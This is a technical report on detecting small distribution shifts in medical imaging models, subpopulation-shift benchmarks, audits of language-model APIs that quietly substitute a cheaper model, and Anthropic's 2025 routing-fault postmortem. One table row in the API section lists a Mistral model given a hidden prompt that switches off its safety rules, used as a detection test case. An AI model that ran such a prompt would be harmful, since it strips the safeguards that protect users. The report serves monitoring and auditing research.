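Detecting a less distinctive group depended heavily on batch size. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once they replaced 40% of the batch. With 500 images, it didn't detect even a 50% replacement. If about half of the X-rays normally come from men, the 40% replacement raises their share to 70%. Counting the men would reveal this change with about 90 patients in each sample.

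The study also includes a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The combined test detected the change, with a delay, by comparing samples of 500 images from different months. The model's average performance across 14 findings barely changed. The pandemic was a favourable case for the test because it brought an unfamiliar pattern of lung damage and also kept many other patients away from hospital. If a new disease had appeared in 1% of the X-rays and nothing else had changed, each sample would have contained about five affected images.

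When Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by changing the proportions of patients from two hospital sites, average performance was again a poor guide. The averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. The researchers note that tracking every finding separately is noisy and hard for staff to follow.

*AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after approval, uses patient records instead of images. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 features detected every batch from a second hospital once the batches contained 500 patients, and raised no false alarms on batches from the first hospital. These tests again compare whole batches, and every patient in a shifted batch comes from the second hospital.

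### Detectable shifts and harmful ones

Medical images can also shift a great deal without harming the model's performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared tissue images from two new hospitals with images from three familiar ones, in batches of 5,000. Images from both new hospitals had MMD scores about 25 times the normal variation. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital but rose slightly at the other, where another measure of shift was twice as large.

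Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated detection from harm more directly. They applied 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays and ran tests on windows of 200 images, all of them altered. A test on the diagnostic networks' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their output scores did so in 52%.

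Badea and colleagues then changed the internal features only in directions that don't affect the final layer's outputs, which stayed the same to within rounding error. The feature test raised an alarm all six times and the output test never did. The two original networks had fallen short of the study's own quality threshold, but two better ones gave the same result. With the better networks, Badea and colleagues also kept the features fixed and added a constant to the outputs. The output test detected the larger offsets, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, but the feature test detected none.

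The retinal study defines its groups by recorded attributes, but a model may do badly on groups that match none of those attributes. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for unrecorded groups in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They automatically sorted similar images into 15 groups and checked how well a model recognised an enlarged heart in each. Its accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position. The smallest of the 15 groups contained 223 of the 22,281 test images, about 1%.

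Some of that spread arises because the method also used the model's predictions to form the groups. In one group, the model labeled nearly every image positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2% of the normal ones. A more worrying group was mostly men with a high body mass index. The model detected about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the enlarged hearts in this group, while its overall accuracy there was 89%.

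## Experiments on language model services that answer some requests with another model

Many companies sell access to the same language models. A customer chooses a model by name but cannot see which model wrote the responses. A company could answer some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one, or misroute requests by accident, as once happened at Anthropic. An auditor who sees only the text must detect that a share π of the answers came from another model.

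In this setting the inputs stay the same and the outputs change, but the difference is still π(B − R), as in a new-group shift. Here R is the distribution of the advertised model's answers and B is the distribution of the substitute's answers.

These experiments are a cleaner test than most of the image experiments. Researchers can collect answers from both models and mix them in any proportion, so they know exactly what share comes from the second model, and nothing else changes with that share. Honest companies also run the same model with slightly different settings, which provides real examples of benign variation. Because every request costs money, an audit usually uses a few hundred requests at most.

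### Tests that compare whole distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced the first widely used test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers with an MMD test. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the test counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

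Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies and flagged 11 of them. One of the companies was Together AI, which Liang co-founded, and all of its services passed. The researchers disclosed this connection in the paper and shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

In the power experiments, every answer came from the changed model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied the share of answers that came from a quantized model rather than the original, in steps of 20 percentage points. They were evaluating other people's methods, including the MMD test. For two large Llama models, the test's power fell to about 5% when the share was 20%, no better than raising alarms at random. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version.

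The theory predicts the drop for the large models, because the test needs about 25 times as many answers when the share is 20%.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor also generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer, including the service's, based on how far down its tokens appear in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, then notes where the service's score ranks among the 100 local scores. The test checks whether these ranks are spread evenly, as they would be if the service ran the same model.

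The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the test's power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%.

| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit weights | 5% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit weights | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 64% | 63% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden prompt that switches off its safety rules | 90% | 80% | 87% |

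If power jumped from zero to 100% at some share, an average power of 39% would put the jump at a share of 61%, and an average of 90% would put it at 10%. Real power curves rise gradually, so these are only rough midpoints, but they suggest that with 100 requests, the rank test starts to detect a drastic change in behaviour at a share of around 10% and a subtle one at a share above 50%.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that their test needs a number of requests inversely proportional to the squared difference between the distribution of ranks and a uniform distribution. In a mixture, that difference is proportional to π, so their test also needs on the order of 1/π² requests.

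### How API-TAIL scores an answer

Tests that detect any difference also flag harmless ones. When Zhu and colleagues ran the MMD test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

API-TAIL, which Mei, Tian and colleagues introduced in *API-TAIL* (October 2026), is designed to ignore such differences. It comes from TokenRhythm, a Chinese AI start-up whose founder, Wang Yunhe, contributed to the study. *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026) reported that the company had reached a valuation of $100 million. TokenRhythm has an interest in the result because it was testing its own method, and it also made the adaptations of the MMD and rank tests used for comparison.

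The auditor needs a local copy of the advertised model. The copy reads each answer from the service and computes the probability it would have given to every token. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 2.3 for one with a probability of 10%. The score of an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the copy expects at that position, and σₜ² is the variance it expects. If the advertised model wrote the answer, z should be near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.

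For example, suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the model chooses between a token with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 10%. An average answer then contains three of the unlikely tokens and scores 0, while an answer with eight of them scores 3.04.

The second step allows for the provider's settings, the most important of which is the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor expects, every answer looks somewhat surprising. API-TAIL therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes a shift that all answers share, but a few very odd answers remain odd. On short answers from one model, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

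Finally, the method counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which varied settings such as temperature, penalties for repeating words and standing instructions. For each configuration, they simulated honest audits and found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 for audits of 200 requests.

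### What API-TAIL detected

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers for about $30. They audited two advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

That figure covers only services with ordinary settings. The study put ten others in a separate category because they used 4-bit weights, added their own standing instructions or ignored the requested temperature. One service that added its own instructions set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Leaving repetition and similar penalties off the list of legitimate configurations raised the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own service from 3.5% to 27% on short answers.

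To measure power, the researchers replaced each answer, with probability π, by one from a substitute model, setting π to 5%, 10% and 25%. The table shows three substitutes for the advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B: one that was easy to detect, one that was hard to detect and one that the method failed to detect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is from a different model family, and Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the advertised model.

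| Substitute | Share π | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short answers | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider, short answers | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer, longer answers | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
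| | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 25% | 4% | 7% | 7% |

Most results were closer to the first group than to the others. With 200 requests and a share of 10%, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. But the hardest substitutes to detect were close relatives of the advertised model, which a provider trying to save money may well choose.

More data did not improve detection in the last group, which is worrying. The substitute was the same Qwen release as in the second group. When it came from the outside provider, API-TAIL detected it 69% of the time on longer answers with 200 requests and a share of 10%. Answers from the developer's own platform apparently score above 3 hardly more often than honest ones. If so, counting answers that score above 3 will not reveal the substitution however many requests the auditor sends, although a different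 statistic might.

The power figures are also probably somewhat too high or too low for any particular provider, because the honest answers in the simulated mixtures all came from a local copy with the default settings, while real providers vary.

### Why averages failed

Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same honest configurations. With these thresholds, 200 requests and a 10% share of substituted answers, both tests had zero power on short answers, even against the Gemma substitute that API-TAIL detected 89% of the time. Having only two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten may have weakened the MMD test, but in a separate check with ten per prompt, it still had zero power against two substitutes at shares of up to 25%.

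Average scores are poor at detecting this kind of substitution. Suppose an audit has 200 answers with normally distributed scores, and a substitute model wrote 20 of them. Four of the 20 score 5 and the rest look ordinary. The average score rises by 4 × 5/200, or 0.1. A harmless setting that raises every score by 0.1 has the same effect on the average, so a test on the average cannot flag the substitute without also flagging the setting.

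In the tail, the harmless setting raises the expected number of scores above 3 from about 0.3 to 0.4, whereas the substitute model raises it by four. Higher criticism relies on the same difference between a few large deviations and many small ones.

Counting extremes alone was not enough, though. Three simpler counts, based on raw likelihoods, token ranks or entropy, had a power of at most 13% in the main comparisons. API-TAIL's count lost all its power in three of the four main comparisons when the researchers set the temperature to 1 instead of fitting it, because one threshold then had to cover every legitimate temperature.

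The evidence also came from very unlikely tokens. Scoring only the 20 most likely tokens at each position reduced power on longer Qwen answers from 69% to 8%.

### How the number of requests grows as the share falls

The results can be used to check the 1/π² rule on individual substitutes, which the pooled image benchmark did not allow. In each of the first two columns of figures below, the expected number of substituted answers is ten. The last column has half the first column's share of substituted answers and four times as many requests.

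| Substitute, short answers | 10% share, 100 requests | 5% share, 200 requests | 5% share, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 53% | 29% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for Qwen | 97% | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for Gemma | 56% | 29% | 51% |

Ten substituted answers were clearly harder to detect among 200 than among 100. When the share of substituted answers was halved, about four times as many requests were needed to restore the same power, as the rule predicts. In all 15 combinations that exclude the substitute API-TAIL could not detect, the first and last columns differ by at most 11 percentage points, with a median difference of two points. Some of these combinations are close to 100% in both columns, so they barely test the rule, but the two columns also agree well in the combinations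 with intermediate values.

The count follows the 1/π² rule because honest answers sometimes score above 3 too. If the counts are Poisson, the power figures imply that an honest batch of 200 short Qwen answers with default settings contains about two such answers. Roughly one in five answers from the old Qwen release scores above 3, compared with about three in four from DeepSeek.

The same estimate suggests that legitimate differences in settings limit how small a share of substituted requests an audit can detect. A threshold of 7 corresponds to a legitimate configuration that produces between three and four such answers per 200, one or two more than the default. If a substitute adds fewer than that, the provider will look like an honest one with unusual settings, even in a very large audit. The smallest detectable share would then be about 1% for DeepSeek and 3% to 5% for the old Qwen release.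 These figures are rough, and an auditor who knew the provider's settings could detect smaller shares.

### A second method that counts odd answers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026, from Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore) presents IRIS, a method that prompts the service for random digits or numbers, because each language model has its own biases when generating them. A classifier scores how atypical each reply is of the advertised model, and the test counts the replies with scores above a threshold.

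With 17 commercial models and 80 requests per audit, average power was 11% when another model answered 5% of requests, 30% at 10%, 67% at 20% and 96% at 50%. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly because the two models were closely related or the advertised one had no distinctive behavior.

Zhang and colleagues also found the rank test weak on mixtures. They tested six Qwen models, with another model answering 20% of requests, and measured how often each method scored a mixed batch of 32 answers as more suspicious than an honest batch. The rate was 63% for the rank test and 99.5% for IRIS, compared with 50% for guessing. They too were comparing rival methods with their own, but it is somewhat reassuring that a separate team reached a similar result with different prompts.

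They then tried raising an alarm as soon as one reply crossed a threshold that honest replies almost never cross. For clearly different models, the number of requests needed for 95% power then grew roughly as 1/π instead of 1/π². A model that differed only slightly in temperature still could not be detected within 256 requests at any share.

The auditor needs a large reference sample. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over n requests, the auditor must set a threshold that each reply from the advertised model crosses with a probability of at most 0.05/n. If none of N reference replies crosses it, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that this probability is below about 3/N. N therefore has to be at least 60 times n, so an audit of 50 requests takes 3,000 reference replies. If another model answers 1% of requests, the audit needs at least 299 requests and therefore about 18,000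 reference replies. A local copy of the model can easily generate that many, but the resulting threshold is valid only for the settings the auditor used.

The provider could remove most of this difficulty by cooperating. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD and rank tests check only whether answers are statistically consistent with a model, and many different answers are. If the provider shares the random seed it used to choose each word, the auditor can predict the advertised model's answer almost exactly. A substituted answer would then usually be detectable on its own, and on the order of 1/π requests would be enough.

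## What subpopulation-shift benchmarks measure

Researchers have built many public datasets in which models fail on a small subgroup. These benchmarks test whether a model stays accurate when the mix of groups changes. They show how badly a model can fail on a group that hardly affects its average accuracy, but they don't test whether anyone would notice that the mix has changed.

### How the benchmarks build their groups

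Most subpopulation-shift benchmarks define groups by combining the correct label with an attribute that should not matter. In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is the background. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land, usually the one that matches the bird's habitat. A model can therefore do well in training by using the background. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

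CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model has to predict whether the person has blond hair. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the shares of CelebA's four groups: 44% women who aren't blond, 41% men who aren't blond, 14% blond women and 1% blond men.

Two benchmarks use text. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether negation words such as "no" or "never" appear, since a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the attributes record mentions of groups such as Muslims or Black people. Comments with such mentions are more often toxic in the training data, so a model may learn to label a comment toxic because it mentions a group.

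CivilComments also belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications. Some WILDS datasets define groups by where the data came from. Camelyon17, for example, contains tissue images from several hospitals, and its test images come from a hospital not in the training data. BREEDS uses the category tree behind ImageNet, a large photo collection, to train and test on different subtypes of the same class. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others.

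Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 such datasets in *Change is Hard*, training more than 10,000 models. The table gives their figures for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples. The last column shows how much average accuracy would fall if the model started getting every input in the smallest group wrong. It assumes that this group is also the one with the lowest accuracy and is as common in use as in training.

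| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Worst-group accuracy | Fall in the average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) | 69.1% | 0.8 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) | 57.6% | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (0.7%) | 66.4% | 0.5 |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 1,003 (0.7%) | 63.2% | 0.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 167,093 | 506 (0.3%) | 41.7% | 0.1 |

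Complete failure on CelebA's blond men would lower overall accuracy by half a percentage point. If overall accuracy starts at 95%, the earlier formula for error rates gives about 32,000 labelled photographs in each sample to detect that fall with 80% power, which is more than the 19,962 in CelebA's whole test set.

Average and worst-group accuracy can be far apart even without any shift. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, report both for MetaShift, a small dataset of cats and dogs. An ordinarily trained model was right on 93.2% of the images but on only 80.0% in its worst group. On Waterbirds, *When to Trust a PFN* reports 98.8% accuracy for birds on their usual background and 87.1% for the others, using a different kind of model. If waterbirds on land were the only group with the lower accuracy, the average over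 the training mix would be

0.988 × 98.8% + 0.012 × 87.1% = 98.7%.

The model would make errors on this group more than ten times as often as on the rest, which would lower its average by 0.1 points.

A model's accuracy on any mix of groups is a weighted average of its accuracies within them, so it can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 80% will therefore be right at least 80% of the time after any change in the prevalence of the same groups. This guarantee fails if the inputs within a group change.

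### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues divide each input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes, which should not affect it. For a picture of a waterbird, the core is the bird and the attribute a is the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

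The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which they assume stays the same. The second is the additional evidence from the background, and the third is how common the label is. Changes in the last two factors give four kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data, like water with waterbirds.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, but not in the test data.
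- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training, but not in the test data.
- **Attribute generalization:** the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training, as in BREEDS.

One dataset can have several of these at once. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation and both kinds of imbalance.

In this report's terms, spurious correlations and the two imbalances are prevalence shifts, and attribute generalization is a new-group shift. The framework has no category for within-group shifts because it keeps each group's distribution fixed and changes only the groups' shares. The software upgrade on five X-ray machines would fit only if the new software version counted as an unseen attribute.

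### Which shifts the training methods help with

Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations and class imbalance, made little difference under attribute imbalance, and did no better than ordinary training on unseen attributes. The method that did best on average trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its final layer on balanced data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 73.7% on CelebA but lowered it slightly on two of the three datasets with unseen attributes.

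To and colleagues made progress on unseen attributes two years later. They also kept the network's features, but replaced the final layer with 15 classifiers, each of which compares an image with one learned prototype per class. A penalty makes the prototypes differ from one another, so that some may suit a rare group. The method works without group labels. They also trained the underlying networks for longer and, for images, with more random cropping and flipping.

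The table shows the two changes separately. All figures are worst-group accuracies without group labels. ImageNetBG tests objects on altered backgrounds, Living17 is part of BREEDS, and NICO++ has images of 60 kinds of object in six settings.

| Dataset | Unseen attributes | Ordinary training (2023) | Final layer retrained (2023) | Longer ordinary training (2025) | Longer training plus prototypes (2025) |
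|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 89.0% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | no | 57.6% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| CheXpert | no | 41.7% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| MultiNLI | no | 66.4% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| ImageNetBG | yes | 76.8% | 74.4% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Living17 | yes | 27.7% | 26.3% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| NICO++ | yes | 35.0% | 38.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

On CheXpert and ImageNetBG, nearly all of the improvement since 2023 comes from better ordinary training. The prototypes add less than two points on those datasets and about ten on Living17. But To and colleagues give 48.0% as the older baseline for Living17, while Yang and colleagues reported 27.7%. That unexplained difference is about twice the gain from the prototypes. So the 2023 finding no longer holds in its strong form, although the evidence of progress on unseen attributes is weaker than the table suggests.

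Group labels still improve worst-group accuracy. When To and colleagues used them for the validation images, it rose from 84.6% to 90.3% on CelebA and from 83.6% to 91.7% on MetaShift. Rudner and colleagues' method, which gives extra weight to rare groups in a small labelled set, reached 90.2% on CelebA.

The obvious way to use group labels in training is to weight every group equally. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 21 times as much as it would without weighting. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show that such weights are usually too extreme, because they make the model depend on the peculiarities of a few examples. They adjusted the weights using held-out data and got statistically significant improvements at the 10% level in 12 of 15 comparisons, with the clearest gains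 on Waterbirds.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives another reason to question equal shares. It calculates the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for 117,649 different training mixes of four groups. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. This is encouraging for anyone who can't collect enough examples of a rare group, though the calculation assumes normally distributed features and unlimited training data.

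Averages can also mislead developers before deployment. A developer usually trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Yang and colleagues found that when they chose by overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy averaged 15 points below the best available across six datasets, and was 31 points below it on CheXpert. Choosing by worst-class accuracy reduced the average gap to 1.8 points and needed no group labels.

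### How precise the scores are

A worst-group accuracy rests on the test examples from one group, which may be few. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test set as in training, there are about 170 of them. For an accuracy of 57.6%, the 95% confidence interval is then

57.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 / 170) = 57.6% ± 7.4 points,

or roughly 50% to 65%. Yang and colleagues report a spread of only ±0.8 points, but that is the variation between three training runs scored on the same photographs. It doesn't include the luck involved in which blond men ended up in the test set. A difference of three points between two methods amounts to about five photographs, although comparing the methods on the same photographs removes some of the noise.

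An operator who monitored this group after deployment would have the same problem. Detecting a ten-point fall in accuracy on the group with 80% power requires about 390 blond men in each sample. At their natural share, that is about 45,000 photographs per sample.

NICO++ probably has a more serious version of this problem. It has 17,483 test images in up to 360 groups, an average of about 49 per group, and some groups must be much smaller. Two methods in the 2023 study scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, and another scored exactly 25.0%. Such simple fractions suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images. The improvement from 33.3% to 50.0% that To and colleagues reported, also identical across runs, may therefore reflect only one or two more correctly classified photographs.

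Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the figure for the class where this share is lowest. For example, a model that labels more people as blond will recognise more of the blond men, but it will also mislabel more people who aren't blond. In a medical system, the equivalent would be more false diagnoses.

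### Test sets in which the rare group is common

Subpopulation-shift benchmarks score a model using group labels that the researchers already have. They don't include a stream of unlabelled inputs, a false-alarm rate or a batch size, so a high score doesn't mean an operator could detect a failure.

Many evaluations also make the rare group much more common than it would be in deployment. Holstege and colleagues weight all groups equally in the test score and mention that the usual Waterbirds validation set is also balanced. Pan and colleagues test on balanced data throughout. This makes sense for measuring robustness, because otherwise the rare group would hardly affect the score.

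A test set with four equal groups would be misleading for testing a detector, because waterbirds on land make up 25% of its images instead of their natural 1.2%. If something changed the appearance of this group alone, a test whose required sample size scales as 1/π², where π is the group's share of the images, would need about 460 times as many images at the natural share. A detector that needed 200 images from the balanced set would need more than 90,000 from the natural mix.

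### Detectors tested on the same datasets

*When to Trust a PFN*, a November 2026 study of models for tabular data, used several of these benchmarks to test detectors. Its models, TabPFN and TabICL, learned from millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. To apply them to images and text, the researchers first used another network to convert each input into a row of numbers.

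The CALD detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep its predictions correct on a set of normal labelled examples while changing its predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the normal examples, which keeps the error on those examples high, but they are easier to meet together when the batch is different. CALD therefore reports a shift when the error on the normal examples is unusually low compared with 50 runs on normal batches.

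The main experiments used batches of 128 inputs, and every input in a shifted batch came from the shifted distribution. The table shows how often three of the detectors raised an alarm on five of the datasets. The accuracy drops are for TabPFN, and the CALD figures are for TabICL.

| Dataset | Normal inputs | Shifted inputs (100% of the batch) | Fall in accuracy, in points | Kolmogorov–Smirnov on output scores | MMD | CALD |
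|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on their usual background | birds on the other background | 11.6 | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | three hospitals | a different hospital | 8.9 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| CivilComments | no group mentioned | a group mentioned | 7.4 | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| CelebA | non-blond women, blond men | blond women, non-blond men | 4.5 | 36% | 46% | 3% |
| Amazon reviews | familiar reviewers | new reviewers | 1.5 | 25% | 34% | 13% |

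The Waterbirds shift was easy to detect, and nine of the 15 other detectors tested caught it at least 97% of the time. CALD's performance depended heavily on the model. With TabPFN, it detected only 46% of the shifted Waterbirds batches and 19% of the Camelyon17 batches.

CALD's supposed advantage is that it ignores harmless shifts, and the study counts the lack of an alarm on CelebA as a success. This is debatable, because TabPFN's error rate on CelebA nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%. The shift counts as benign only because this increase was just under the study's 4.8-point threshold. With about 1,500 labelled examples instead of 1,280, the same increase would have counted as harmful. CALD's score also responded to the shift in most runs, but in the direction that doesn't trigger an alarm.

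The researchers also used shifted batches to help choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, and an operator wouldn't have those batches. A single fixed rate did about as well on average but clearly worse on some datasets.

The CelebA experiment provides almost no information about the dataset's rare group, blond men. It treats both blond men and the much larger group of non-blond women as normal inputs. Blond men make up about 2% of these inputs, so a batch of 128 contains two or three of them.

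Another experiment mixed birds on the wrong background into normal Waterbirds batches, so that they made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the batch. With TabPFN, CALD scored a mixed batch as more suspicious than a normal one 94% of the time at a share of 50%, 97% at 75% and every time at 100%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data. If CALD's signal shrinks in proportion to the share, as the standard tests' signals do, the 94% would fall to about 51% at that share. This is a rough extrapolation from a single figure, but a batch of 128 images would contain only one or two such birds on average, and about 22% of batches would contain none.

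## Rare failures in deployed systems that aggregate monitoring missed

In August 2025, a fault in the service behind Anthropic's Claude language models began to degrade about 0.8% of one model's answers, and the company's evaluations did not detect it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached the last platform on 18 September.

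The fault was in how the company served the model. Users kept sending the same kinds of requests, so no test on inputs could have detected it. But the distribution of answers changed, again by π(B − R), where B is now the distribution of answers from the wrong servers.

The table applies the earlier formulas to three stages of the error. Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that resells access to Claude. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the last column assumes the model passes 80% of test tasks normally and 60% when they go to the wrong server.

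| Stage | Share misrouted | Requests for a 95% chance of including a misrouted one | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, complete displacement | Average pass rate, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 | 1.1 million | 19 million |
| Sonnet 4 from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 | 58,000 | 980,000 |
| Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | 16% | 18 | 140 | 2,600 |

At a share of 0.8%, the average pass rate would fall from 80% to 79.84%. Rerunning the same tasks each time would remove some of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, but a fall that small would still be easy to miss. In the worst hour, a few thousand tasks would have been enough to detect the fall.

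The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too. Some users therefore had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Because misrouted requests came in clusters, n in these formulas should count conversations instead of requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. This share can be much higher than 0.8% because a programming session can involve many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error.

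### Low power was only one of the causes

Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its real production systems to catch errors like this one. This suggests that many of the earlier evaluations never passed through the faulty routing. If so, the error affected none of the tasks in those evaluations, and increasing their number from a hundred to a million would not have revealed it.

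Even when an evaluation triggered the error, the scores may not have reflected it. Anthropic reports that its evaluations didn't capture the degradation users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In that case, B and R, in the notation above, were closer together when measured by the evaluation's pass mark than when measured by the experience of a user who saw the mistakes.

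Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error. One, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The other sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause.

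Privacy rules made this harder to investigate, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic had millions of users, so getting 58,000 requests would have been easy, but it probably had far fewer answers that someone was allowed to read and grade.

The stray Thai characters are the easiest of the three faults to test for. As with the black images, a single one is suspicious if it appears in an answer to an English question unrelated to Thai, and Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The dropped words need a different kind of check. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn on the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code directly, and on Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. Hearn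 has a point, at least about this bug, because a program can compare the words that the fast approximate method selects with those that the exact method selects, without judging any answers. But the bug appeared only with certain configurations, so the test would have had to include those.

Anthropic could probably have identified the requests affected by the routing error, since a company normally knows which server handled each request. If the evaluation had run separately on each type of server, about 80 tasks per type would have been enough to distinguish an 80% pass rate from a 60% one. But someone would first have had to suspect the servers, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

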